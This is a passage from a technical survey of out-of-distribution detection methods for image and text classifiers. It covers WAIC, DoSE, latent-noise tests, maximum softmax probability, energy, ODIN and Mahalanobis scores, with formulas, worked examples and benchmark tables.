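If a high likelihood for foreign images is an estimation error, separately trained models might make different errors. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train five density models from different random starting points and compute the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), the mean of their log-likelihoods minus the variance. As an OOD score, with the sign turned,

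$$S(x) = \operatorname{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \operatorname{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of one model in the ensemble. The ensemble takes five times as much training and five likelihood evaluations per input, but no OOD data.

For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, using WAIC instead of a single model's likelihood raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 to 1.000 and on CelebA from 0.756 to 0.997. With VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.423 to 0.766. On a set of credit-card transactions, some of them fraudulent, it barely changed, from 0.946 to 0.947.

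Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC worked, since they too believed that house numbers have high density but lie outside the typical set. If so, every model in the ensemble could estimate the density correctly, leaving no disagreement to detect. They checked this on ensembles of Gaussians fitted to Gaussian data, where WAIC, like the likelihood, was most favourable at the centre. They tentatively attributed the result on images to the likelihoods of house numbers being very sensitive to a model's starting point and settings.

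Other researchers have not been able to reproduce it. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, all from ensembles of five.

| Test | Density model | Likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2018 | Glow | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Ren and colleagues, 2019 | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.146 |
| Bomatter and colleagues, 2026 | Flow matching | 0.105 | 0.332 |

Bomatter and colleagues found that the variance was not consistently higher for house numbers than for photographs, and the two sets of values overlapped heavily. They hypothesize that flow matching gives much more stable likelihoods than Glow does, so the likelihoods differ little from model to model. Two facts count against this as a full explanation.

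In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues failed to reproduce the WAIC result with five Glow models. The WAIC values of house numbers either overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or were more favourable. Using the original optimiser and stopping rule made no difference.

The other is that the variance in the 2026 test was substantial. With negligible variance, WAIC would have ranked images much as the likelihood does, but for models trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.745. The models' disagreement changed the ranking but was a poor indicator of where an image came from.

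The formula also has the weakness of subtracting a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so the balance between them depends on the units. In the Glow experiment described earlier, house numbers had log-likelihoods about 2,290 nats higher than photographs. A standard deviation of 48 nats between models, or only 0.02 bits per dimension, is enough to cancel this gap, because $48^2$ is about 2,300. Computing WAIC in bits per dimension instead gives a gap of 1.075 and a variance of about 0.0005, so the correction has almost no effect. Two teams with identical models could therefore get very different results by using different units, and a small difference between training runs could decide whether the method works.

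### Density of States Estimation

A likelihood combines several quantities, so two images can have the same likelihood even when those quantities differ. In a flow, the latent term and the log-determinant can even have opposite effects on the likelihood, as they do for house numbers under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, so examining them separately might reveal more than their sum.

Density of States Estimation (DoSE), the method of Morningstar and colleagues, does this with any set of statistics $T_1, \dots, T_D$ that one can compute from a trained model. The name comes from physics, where the density of states is the number of configurations of a system that share a given value of some quantity. For each statistic, the method records its values on the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and estimates how common each value is. The OOD score is

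$$S(x) = -\sum_{d=1}^{D} \log\left[\frac{1}{n h_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi\!\left(\frac{T_d(x) - T_d(x_i)}{h_d}\right)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is a kernel density estimate. It is a sum of bumps $\phi$ of width $h_d$, one centered on each training value, so it is high where training values are frequent. Unlike the typicality test, it doesn't require the usual values to lie around the average. If the training likelihoods form two clusters, a value in the empty region between them gets a high OOD score, even if it equals the average.

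Morningstar and colleagues also explain why a good density model need not give a good test for single inputs. Let $p$ be the true source and $q$ the model, and consider batches of $s$ inputs drawn from $p$. The probability that a batch's average code length differs from the entropy of $p$ by at least $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)^2 + \frac{1}{s}\operatorname{Var}_p(\log q(x))\right].$$

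Ordinary training reduces only the divergence. The variance term shrinks as the batch grows, but a single input gets no such reduction, so familiar inputs may score far from the entropy. Nobody can compute the bound directly, because the entropy of the true source is unknown. When Morningstar and colleagues estimated it, several statistics did about equally well, so they combine the statistics instead of choosing one.

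Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent. This assumption is false for a flow if the set contains the log-likelihood, the latent term and the log-determinant, because any two of them determine the third, and the sum then counts some of the evidence more than once. Morningstar and colleagues avoid the assumption in a variant that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values of all the statistics together. Using Glow and a type of VAE, they report that both versions beat other unsupervised detectors.

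In the 2026 tests, which used the version with separate density estimates and those three statistics, DoSE did only slightly better than the typicality test, scoring 0.802 on SVHN and 0.432 on CelebA for the CIFAR-10 model. Like the typicality test, it wrongly assigns some of the highest OOD scores to plain CIFAR-10 photographs with unusually high likelihoods, because the likelihood is one of its statistics.

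### Testing the latent noise

The typicality test needs batches because one image supplies only one likelihood. With a flow, a single image can supply a large sample to test. A perfect flow maps an ID image to a draw from a standard Gaussian, so the 3,072 entries of the latent vector are independent draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian.

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues tested how well latent vectors fit the Gaussian, but according to Bomatter and colleagues, their method works on groups of inputs and does not directly apply to single ones. A simpler test for single images uses only the length of the latent vector. Choi and colleagues measured how far each vector lay from the shell of radius 55.4 on which Gaussian draws concentrate. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.744 on SVHN but 0.229 on CelebA. The test did poorly partly because the ID photographs also fell short of the shell,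 with the average radii for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA all between 42 and 54.

Signal in the Noise, the method of Bomatter and colleagues, runs the flow backwards from image to noise and computes two statistics of the result. The Anderson–Darling statistic tests whether the entries have the right distribution. It sorts them so that $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(D)}$ and compares them with the cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ of the standard Gaussian:

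$$A = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

A wrong mean, variance or shape makes $A$ larger. But sorting discards the positions of the entries, so a vector could pass this test even if its entries form an obvious pattern.

The other statistic, $C$, detects such patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits the latent vector into waves of different frequencies. In pure noise, the power of the waves varies randomly, with a standard deviation equal to its mean. In a regular pattern, such as a chessboard, a few frequencies hold most of the power. $C$ is the standard deviation of the power divided by its mean, so it is about 1 for noise and larger for patterns. $C$ does not depend on scale, so doubling every entry leaves it unchanged, but $A$ would detect that change.

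Bomatter and colleagues combine the two by finding the share of held-out ID images with a smaller or equal $A$, doing the same for $C$, and taking the larger share as the OOD score. An image whose $A$ exceeds that of 97% of ID images and whose $C$ exceeds that of 60% scores 0.97. The table compares this score with the others on single images, using the same flow-matching models.

| ID | OOD | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | WAIC | Signal in the Noise |
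|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

The new score is the only one that stays above 0.5 on every pair without a large loss on the easy ones. Most of its lead over DoSE comes from the statistics it uses rather than how it combines them. When Bomatter and colleagues combined $A$ and $C$ with kernel density estimates, as DoSE does, the AUROC on SVHN was still 0.915. But 0.671 is a weak result for telling faces from animals and vehicles, which anyone could do easily.

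On the 19 kinds of artificial damage in CIFAR-10-C, Signal in the Noise had an average AUROC of 0.85 with the CIFAR-10 model, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It was much better than DoSE on JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.65) but worse on reduced contrast (0.60 against 0.70). These averages measure sensitivity to covariate shift, which some designers don't want a detector to flag.

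The team that devised the method produced all of these figures and ran the competing methods itself. WAIC's proposers also reported its AUROC of 1.000, so an independent test with other flows would add a good deal of confidence.

#### The false-alarm guarantee

The combined score needs its own calibration. Flagging every image with a score above 0.95 would give an ID image two chances to be flagged, and the false-alarm rate would be nearly 10% if the two statistics were independent. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use half of the held-back ID images to turn $A$ and $C$ into shares and the other half to set the threshold on the combined score.

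For a target rate $\alpha$ and $n$ held-back images in total, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This holds even if the flow is a poor model, because the calibration uses the scores that ID images actually receive. A poor flow leads to more missed OOD inputs instead.

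The bound is loose. With 5,000 images, the size of their CIFAR-10 validation set, and 95% confidence, a target of 5% guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below about 20%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about a million images. In practice, the measured rates followed the targets closely. For a tighter guarantee, a designer can apply the conformal $p$-value of Bates and colleagues to the second half of the images, which keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below the target.

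#### Plain backgrounds

The method fails on some images with large areas of a single colour. The flow does not turn these areas into proper noise, and their outlines remain visible in the latent vector. The Anderson–Darling statistic is then high whether the image is a house number or an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph of an object against a plain background. Bomatter and colleagues think the cause is probably the flow's network, a UNet, which processes images with convolutions at several resolutions. If so, a different network might fix the problem without any change to the test. With the UNet, plain ID photographs cause false alarms, as they do for typicality and DoSE, although those methods flag them because their likelihood is high.

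## Maximum softmax probability, the standard baseline

Unlike a density model, a classifier has to learn features that distinguish one class from another. The probability it assigns to its predicted class also serves as an OOD score, with no extra computation.

### From logits to a score

A classifier with $K$ classes produces one raw output, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

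$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The MSP is the largest softmax probability, and the OOD score is its negative, $S(x) = -\max_k p_k$. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the MSP is 0.936 and the OOD score is −0.936. Below, "confidence" means the MSP itself, which lies between $1/K$ and 1.

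Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −4, −7 and −8 also give a confidence of 0.936. A separate yes-or-no output for each class, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, would give every class a probability below 2%. Separate outputs can reject every class, but softmax must divide a total probability of 1 among them. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of OOD detectors for plant diseases, warns that this competition between classes can inflate confidence on OOD inputs.

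### Why confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training raises the logit of the correct class above the others on the training images. The network learns features that occur together in a class, such as the wheels, cab and flat sides of a truck. An out-of-distribution image usually has only a few of these features, or a mixture from several classes, so the top logit leads by less. This lowers confidence even though the network was not trained to give low confidence on such images. If logits of 4, 1 and 0 shrink by half to 2, 0.5 and 0, confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.736.

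This is only a tendency. A foreign image with strong features of one class can get very high confidence, and an input can be foreign without confusing the classifier at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel found the second problem in speech. They trained a classifier to identify the speech sound in short stretches of clean recordings, then mixed in noise from places such as airports and restaurants. The error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%. MSP had an average AUROC of 0.80 over eight kinds of noise and a set of Chinese recordings. An extra module, trained to tell clean recordings from artificially noised ones, reached 0.97 on the same data, so much of the detectable difference didn't affect the classifier's confidence.

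### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel released their paper as a preprint in 2016 and presented it at ICLR in 2017. They trained classifiers for images, text and speech in the usual way, without OOD data, and used MSP to separate ordinary test data from data drawn from another source. The MNIST classifier was a small fully connected network, and the CIFAR classifiers were much larger convolutional networks. Most of the text classifiers were tiny by current standards. The one for film reviews averaged word vectors and applied a linear layer.

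| Training data | OOD data | Mean confidence on OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.65 | 0.75 |
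| Newswire text, tagged by part of speech | Tweets | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Newswire text, tagged by part of speech | Weblogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The newsgroup posts all come from one collection and differ mainly in subject, which may be why detection is harder there. But a shared collection doesn't always make detection hard. When Hendrycks and Gimpel held out some subjects from two sets of Reuters news stories, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.95.

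The weblog result is the weakest, but it is also the least clearly a failure. The tagger labels each word's part of speech, and the same labels apply to weblogs. This is a mild covariate shift, since the weblogs are close to newswire in style, so the tagger's high confidence may often have been justified.

The image results may be somewhat too favourable. The paper describes its ID set both as all test images and as only the correctly classified ones, and its base rates suggest that the CIFAR experiments used the latter. ID images made up 33% of the CIFAR-10/SUN test and 27% of the CIFAR-100/SUN test, although both CIFAR test sets contain 10,000 images. If both tests used the same number of SUN scenes, some CIFAR-100 images must have been left out, which is consistent with the CIFAR-100 classifier's higher error rate. Leaving out misclassified images helps MSP because they tend to have low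 confidence. If the misclassified CIFAR-100 images, 20.7% of the test set, were indistinguishable from SUN scenes, including them would lower the AUROC from 0.91 to about 0.83. The true drop would probably be smaller, because their mean confidence was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the scenes.

### Good rankings from badly calibrated probabilities

MSP detected Gaussian noise images with an AUROC of 0.90, even though the MNIST classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on them.

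A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. On noise, every prediction is wrong, so a confidence of 91% is useless as a probability. The AUROC can still be high, because it depends only on whether noise images get lower confidence than digits, and digits usually get a confidence very close to 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports a mean confidence of 0.991 on test digits for its own MNIST classifier.

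Suppose three noise images have confidences of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.98, and three digits have 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999. The noise images average 0.91. There are nine ways to pair a noise image with a digit, and the digit has the higher confidence in all of them except 0.98 against 0.97, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Poor calibration does matter to anyone who chooses a threshold by reading the confidence as a probability. A threshold of 0.9 would accept two of the three noise images, while 0.96 would accept only one and still keep every digit. Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out ID data, as for any other OOD score, avoids the problem.

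Better calibration on ID data would not make the confidence a probability that an input is ID. Researchers usually measure calibration on inputs whose correct label is among the known classes. A ten-class classifier is always wrong on a new kind of object, but its confidence can't fall below 0.1.

Extreme overconfidence can also damage the ranking. In a ten-class classifier, if the top logit leads all the others by 20, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the MSP to exactly 1. All such inputs then tie, whether ID or OOD.

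### Confident errors far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a large class of networks must become overconfident far from their training data. The theorem covers ReLU networks, which combine linear operations with a function that replaces negative values by zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within region $l$, the logits are an affine function of the input,

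$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l,$$

where the matrix $V^l$ has one row for each class. The theorem requires that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there are a scaling factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the confidence tends to 1. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume.

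Increasing $\alpha$ moves the input outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line eventually enters one and never leaves it. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by an ever larger margin. If the logits of three classes are $2\alpha$, $\alpha$ and 0, the confidence is 0.665 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, only delays this rise in confidence.

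The condition on the rows is mild, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. The need for unbounded inputs is a more serious restriction, because pixel values have a fixed range and the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. It also doesn't cover transformers, whose attention and normalisation layers aren't piecewise affine.

Hein and colleagues therefore tested images as well. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise until a classifier reached a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. A factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values above the valid range, so they then reduced any value above the range to its maximum. Each of their four classifiers still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

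MSP did even worse when Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise and changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 of the range to make the classifier as confident as possible. The mean confidence rose to 1.000 for all four classifiers, and no AUROC was above 0.035. On the unmodified noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 0.825, compared with 0.949 on its own test images, and MSP had an AUROC of 0.827. The modified images are unlikely to occur in practice unless someone is trying to fool the detector.

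They also trained the classifier to give every class the same probability on this kind of worst-case noise. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which contains house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of similar objects, it barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852.

### Confusing hard inputs with foreign ones

MSP is low whenever the classifier splits probability between known labels, which also happens with difficult in-distribution inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the digits that the MNIST classifier got wrong had a mean confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.92 for NotMNIST letters. A threshold strict enough to reject a typical letter would therefore also reject a typical misclassified digit.

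This is an advantage for predicting errors. MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions on ID images with an AUROC of 0.97 for MNIST, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) likewise finds that simple probability scores do best at this task, for both convolutional networks and transformers. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a finding that many methods that beat MSP at OOD detection are worse at telling correct from incorrect ID predictions. A system that has to detect both OOD inputs and misclassified ID inputs may therefore get worse at the latter if it replaces MSP.

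MSP also mistakes OOD images for ID ones more often than one would expect from the usual AUROCs. Li and colleagues tested it with a range of image classifiers and several OOD datasets, and found an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Around two thirds of the OOD images passed as ID because the classifier gave one of its known labels a high probability.

### Dependence on training

MSP can give quite different results on the same pair of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, it had an AUROC of 0.710 with Hein and colleagues' classifier and 0.827 with the network Lee and Kang (2026) trained for *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*.

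The two networks may have differed in design as well as training. Lee and Kang's ImageNet results allow a cleaner comparison, because two of their classifiers share the ResNet-50 architecture and differ only in their training recipe. MSP's average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.811 with one recipe and 0.775 with the other. (The energy score, a different function of the same logits, lost far more.)

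Greater accuracy doesn't reliably improve detection either. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study of 56 ResNet-50 training recipes and 21 detectors, in which the mean AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe and then fell slightly. The later recipes used strong regularisation, such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Teaching a classifier to give blended answers changes what a low MSP means, so it probably affects the score.

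### Entropy of the softmax

MSP uses only the largest probability. The entropy of the softmax uses all of them:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

The entropy of the softmax probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log_2 K$ when all $K$ classes have the same probability. High entropy indicates an OOD input, so the score needs no change of sign. The logits 4, 1 and 0 give 0.40 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58.

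Entropy and MSP rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are more. Suppose two images both have an MSP of 0.5. If one other class has all the remaining probability for the first image, its entropy is 1 bit. If 500 other classes share the remaining probability equally for the second, its entropy is about 5.5 bits. The second image is therefore much more suspicious by entropy, which seems reasonable, since it is ordinary for a classifier to split its probability between two breeds of dog but not among 500 classes.

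MSP and entropy often give similar results. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax from a uniform distribution, which equals $\log_2 K - H(x)$ and so ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and found that its results correlated highly with those of MSP. The differences are larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but they don't consistently favour entropy. Li and colleagues found that, with a ResNet-50, entropy wrongly accepted 52.2% of texture images at the FPR95 threshold, compared with 66.2% for MSP. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects from classes outside the 1,000, entropy wrongly accepted 82.0%, compared with 77.4% for MSP.

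### Results on current models

Lee and Kang scored 11 public ImageNet classifiers. The table gives MSP's AUROC for seven of them on SSB-hard (images from classes close to ImageNet's), on iNaturalist plants, and averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Classifier | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.674 | 0.871 | 0.784 |
| ResNet-50, older recipe | 0.721 | 0.884 | 0.811 |
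| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 0.684 | 0.848 | 0.775 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.689 | 0.882 | 0.806 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.755 | 0.895 | 0.803 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.796 | 0.948 | 0.875 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.821 | 0.977 | 0.894 |

Newer designs can help a lot, but they don't always. The small ResNet-18 does better than the larger ResNet-50 with the newer recipe. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, also found that ConvNeXt and transformer classifiers don't consistently beat ResNets. Some of the gain may come from pretraining. The two best classifiers in the table were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with thousands of additional classes, so they may already have been trained on some of the classes that are supposed to be new. Pretraining can't explain all of the gain, because DeiT3, which was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, averaged only 0.815.

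FPR95 figures for these models may not be comparable across papers. For ConvNeXt-B with OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs, as OOD, *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) and Lee and Kang both report an MSP AUROC of 0.831, but their FPR95 values are 74.7% and 59.2%, respectively. Such a gap could arise if the two papers used opposite definitions of FPR95.

Mistakes in ImageNet itself provide a more demanding test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on a difference in photographic style. Across eight classifiers, MSP's AUROC ranged from 0.717 to 0.757 and its FPR95 from 70.5% to 85.8%. The AUROC was 0.718 with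 a ResNet-50 and 0.753 with a classifier built on DINOv3, with about 260 times as many parameters. These images are unusually hard, since people had already mistaken them for known classes, but a larger classifier alone has done little to help MSP detect new classes that closely resemble known ones.

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images and their captions, and can classify an image by comparing it with the written class names. We can compute the maximum softmax probability for these models by using the similarities as logits. Across eight such models, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that this score had an average FPR95 of 79.7% on the 655 images and 41.8% on iNaturalist plants. On the 655 images, entropy had the best AUROC of the seven logit-based scores for five of the eight models.

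Large language models can also act as classifiers by assigning a probability to each possible label. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested four of them on symptom descriptions with six possible labels, and added plausible descriptions that fitted none of the labels, such as descriptions of migraine. The entropy of the logit-based probabilities on these added descriptions was 1.0–2.1 bits, out of a maximum of 2.58. An even choice between two labels would have an entropy of 1 bit. These figures show unwarranted confidence, but as with the noise images, how well the score detects such descriptions depends on whether familiar ones have even lower entropy.

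### Why MSP remains the reference point

MSP needs no OOD data, retraining or tuning, and the classifier already computes it. It requires only the class probabilities, not the network's internal features or logits, so it works with a service that returns nothing else. Some tasks require adjustments. In one speech recogniser, Hendrycks and Gimpel had to leave out a "blank" symbol before applying softmax because the recogniser predicted it with high confidence most of the time.

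MSP is also hard to beat consistently. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a medical-imaging benchmark in which no other score outperformed it across all sources of failure. Researchers still use it for text as well as images. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) includes it among the baselines for a RoBERTa language model that sorts users' requests by intent.

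Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to compute MSP on their own classifiers rather than compare new methods with the figures in their paper. Switching between the two ResNet-50 recipes alone changed MSP's average AUROC by 0.036, so a new score tested on one network could appear to beat published MSP figures from another by that much without being any better than MSP.

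## Other baselines taken from a trained classifier, and how they compare

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which are already a summary of a longer vector of features inside the network. Several other baseline scores use the logits or the features directly. Like MSP, they work on an already trained classifier, although some also need its training data or a few settings.

### Maximum logit and energy

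For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the maximum logit score and the energy are

$$S_{\max}(x) = -\max_k z_k, \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

Neither stores any data or needs tuning. Taking the logarithm of the MSP shows how the three scores are related:

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} = \max_k z_k + E(x).$$

For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the energy is −4.066, so the log of the MSP is 4 − 4.066 = −0.066 and the MSP is 0.936. Adding 10 to every logit raises the largest logit to 14 and lowers the energy to −14.066. These changes cancel, so the MSP is still 0.936. The input with the larger logits is therefore much more in-distribution according to the maximum logit and the energy, but both inputs have the same MSP.

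The overall level of the logits can help detect out-of-distribution inputs because each logit is a weighted sum of features. An image with few features of any known class tends to get low logits for every class, and MSP does not detect this unless the gaps between the logits also shrink.

The difference matters most when there are many classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a photograph of a husky logits of 12 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for everything else. Its MSP is only 0.498, because the two breeds split the probability. An OOD image with one logit of 7 and zeros elsewhere has an MSP of 0.523, so MSP wrongly rates the husky as more likely to be OOD. The maximum logit (12 against 7) and the energy (−12.7 against −7.6) both rank the images correctly. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the maximum logit as a baseline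 for large sets of classes, and notes that its advantage is hard to see in small-scale tests.

Negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by exactly $-\log$ MSP, which is at most $\log K$ (6.9 for 1,000 classes) and close to zero when one class dominates. Logits of 4, 4 and 4 have the same maximum as 4, 1 and 0, but a lower energy (−5.10 against −4.07). Energy therefore ranks an image that strongly resembles three classes as more in-distribution than one that resembles a single class, while MSP ranks them the other way round.

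The maximum logit ignores all the other classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) considers this a weakness and finds that a softmax score with a suitable temperature generally separates ID from OOD data better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the maximum logit with some of the next-largest logits, choosing how many for each model. It reports an FPR95 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone on ImageNet.

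#### Energy as a density

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) takes the name from energy-based models, which define a density as

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If the classifier's energy defined the true density in this way, the energy would equal the negative log-likelihood up to a constant.

But ordinary training does not fit this density. The loss for an image with label $y$ is $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which stays the same if we add a constant to all of the image's logits, and this constant can differ between images. Two classifiers can therefore make identical predictions with identical losses and still rank images by energy in opposite orders. In practice, training tends to lower the energy of ID data, as Salehi and colleagues note, but how well this separates ID from OOD inputs depends on the network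 and how it was trained.

A designer with some OOD data can train the energy directly, by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\max(0, E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}}))^2.$$

This pushes ID energies below $m_{\text{in}}$ and OOD energies above $m_{\text{out}}$. For plant diseases, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* set both margins from the original classifier's energies on ID and OOD validation images.

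### ODIN

ODIN keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, then moves every pixel value by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the largest probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x; T)\big), \qquad S(x) = -\max_k p_k(\tilde{x}; T).$$

The temperature changes the ranking as well as the size of the scores. When $T$ is large, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$, and the largest probability is approximately

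$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar{z}}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. At a high temperature, the softmax therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average. The husky's lead is about 12 and the foreign image's is about 7, which corrects MSP's mistake. Adding 10 to every logit still makes no difference, as with MSP.

ODIN's change to the pixels raises the log-probability by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. This change helps when the sum is larger for ID images, as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* found, and hurts when the sum is larger for OOD images. ODIN stores no training data, but it needs two passes through the network and one gradient computation for each input, so it can't run on a service that returns only probabilities.

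ODIN's main weakness is that it requires choosing $T$ and $\epsilon$. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method tried 21 values of $\epsilon$ on an equal mix of ID and OOD images, and repeated the search for each OOD dataset. The resulting figures therefore describe a detector tuned to the same kind of OOD data used in the test. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) also searched over temperatures of 1, 10, 100, 500 and 1,000. *Generalized ODIN* changes the search so that it needs no OOD data.

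### Mahalanobis distance

Scores based on internal features usually take them from the last layer before the logits. Let $\phi(x)$ be this vector of features, which has 1,024 entries in SwinV2-B, a transformer for images. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance matrix that all classes share. From $N$ training images with labels $y_i$, one computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and

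$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\phi(x_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big)\big(\phi(x_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big)^{\top}.$$

The OOD score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S(x) = \min_c \big(\phi(x) - \mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(x) - \mu_c\big).$$

The inverse covariance scales each displacement relative to the normal spread in its direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 within a class. A displacement of 2 along the first feature adds $2^2/4 = 1$ to the score, while the same displacement along the second adds $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

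The score has no settings to tune. For 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, the means and the covariance matrix contain about 2.1 million numbers, or roughly 8 megabytes. The 2018 version also used features from earlier layers, but most later work uses only those from the last layer.

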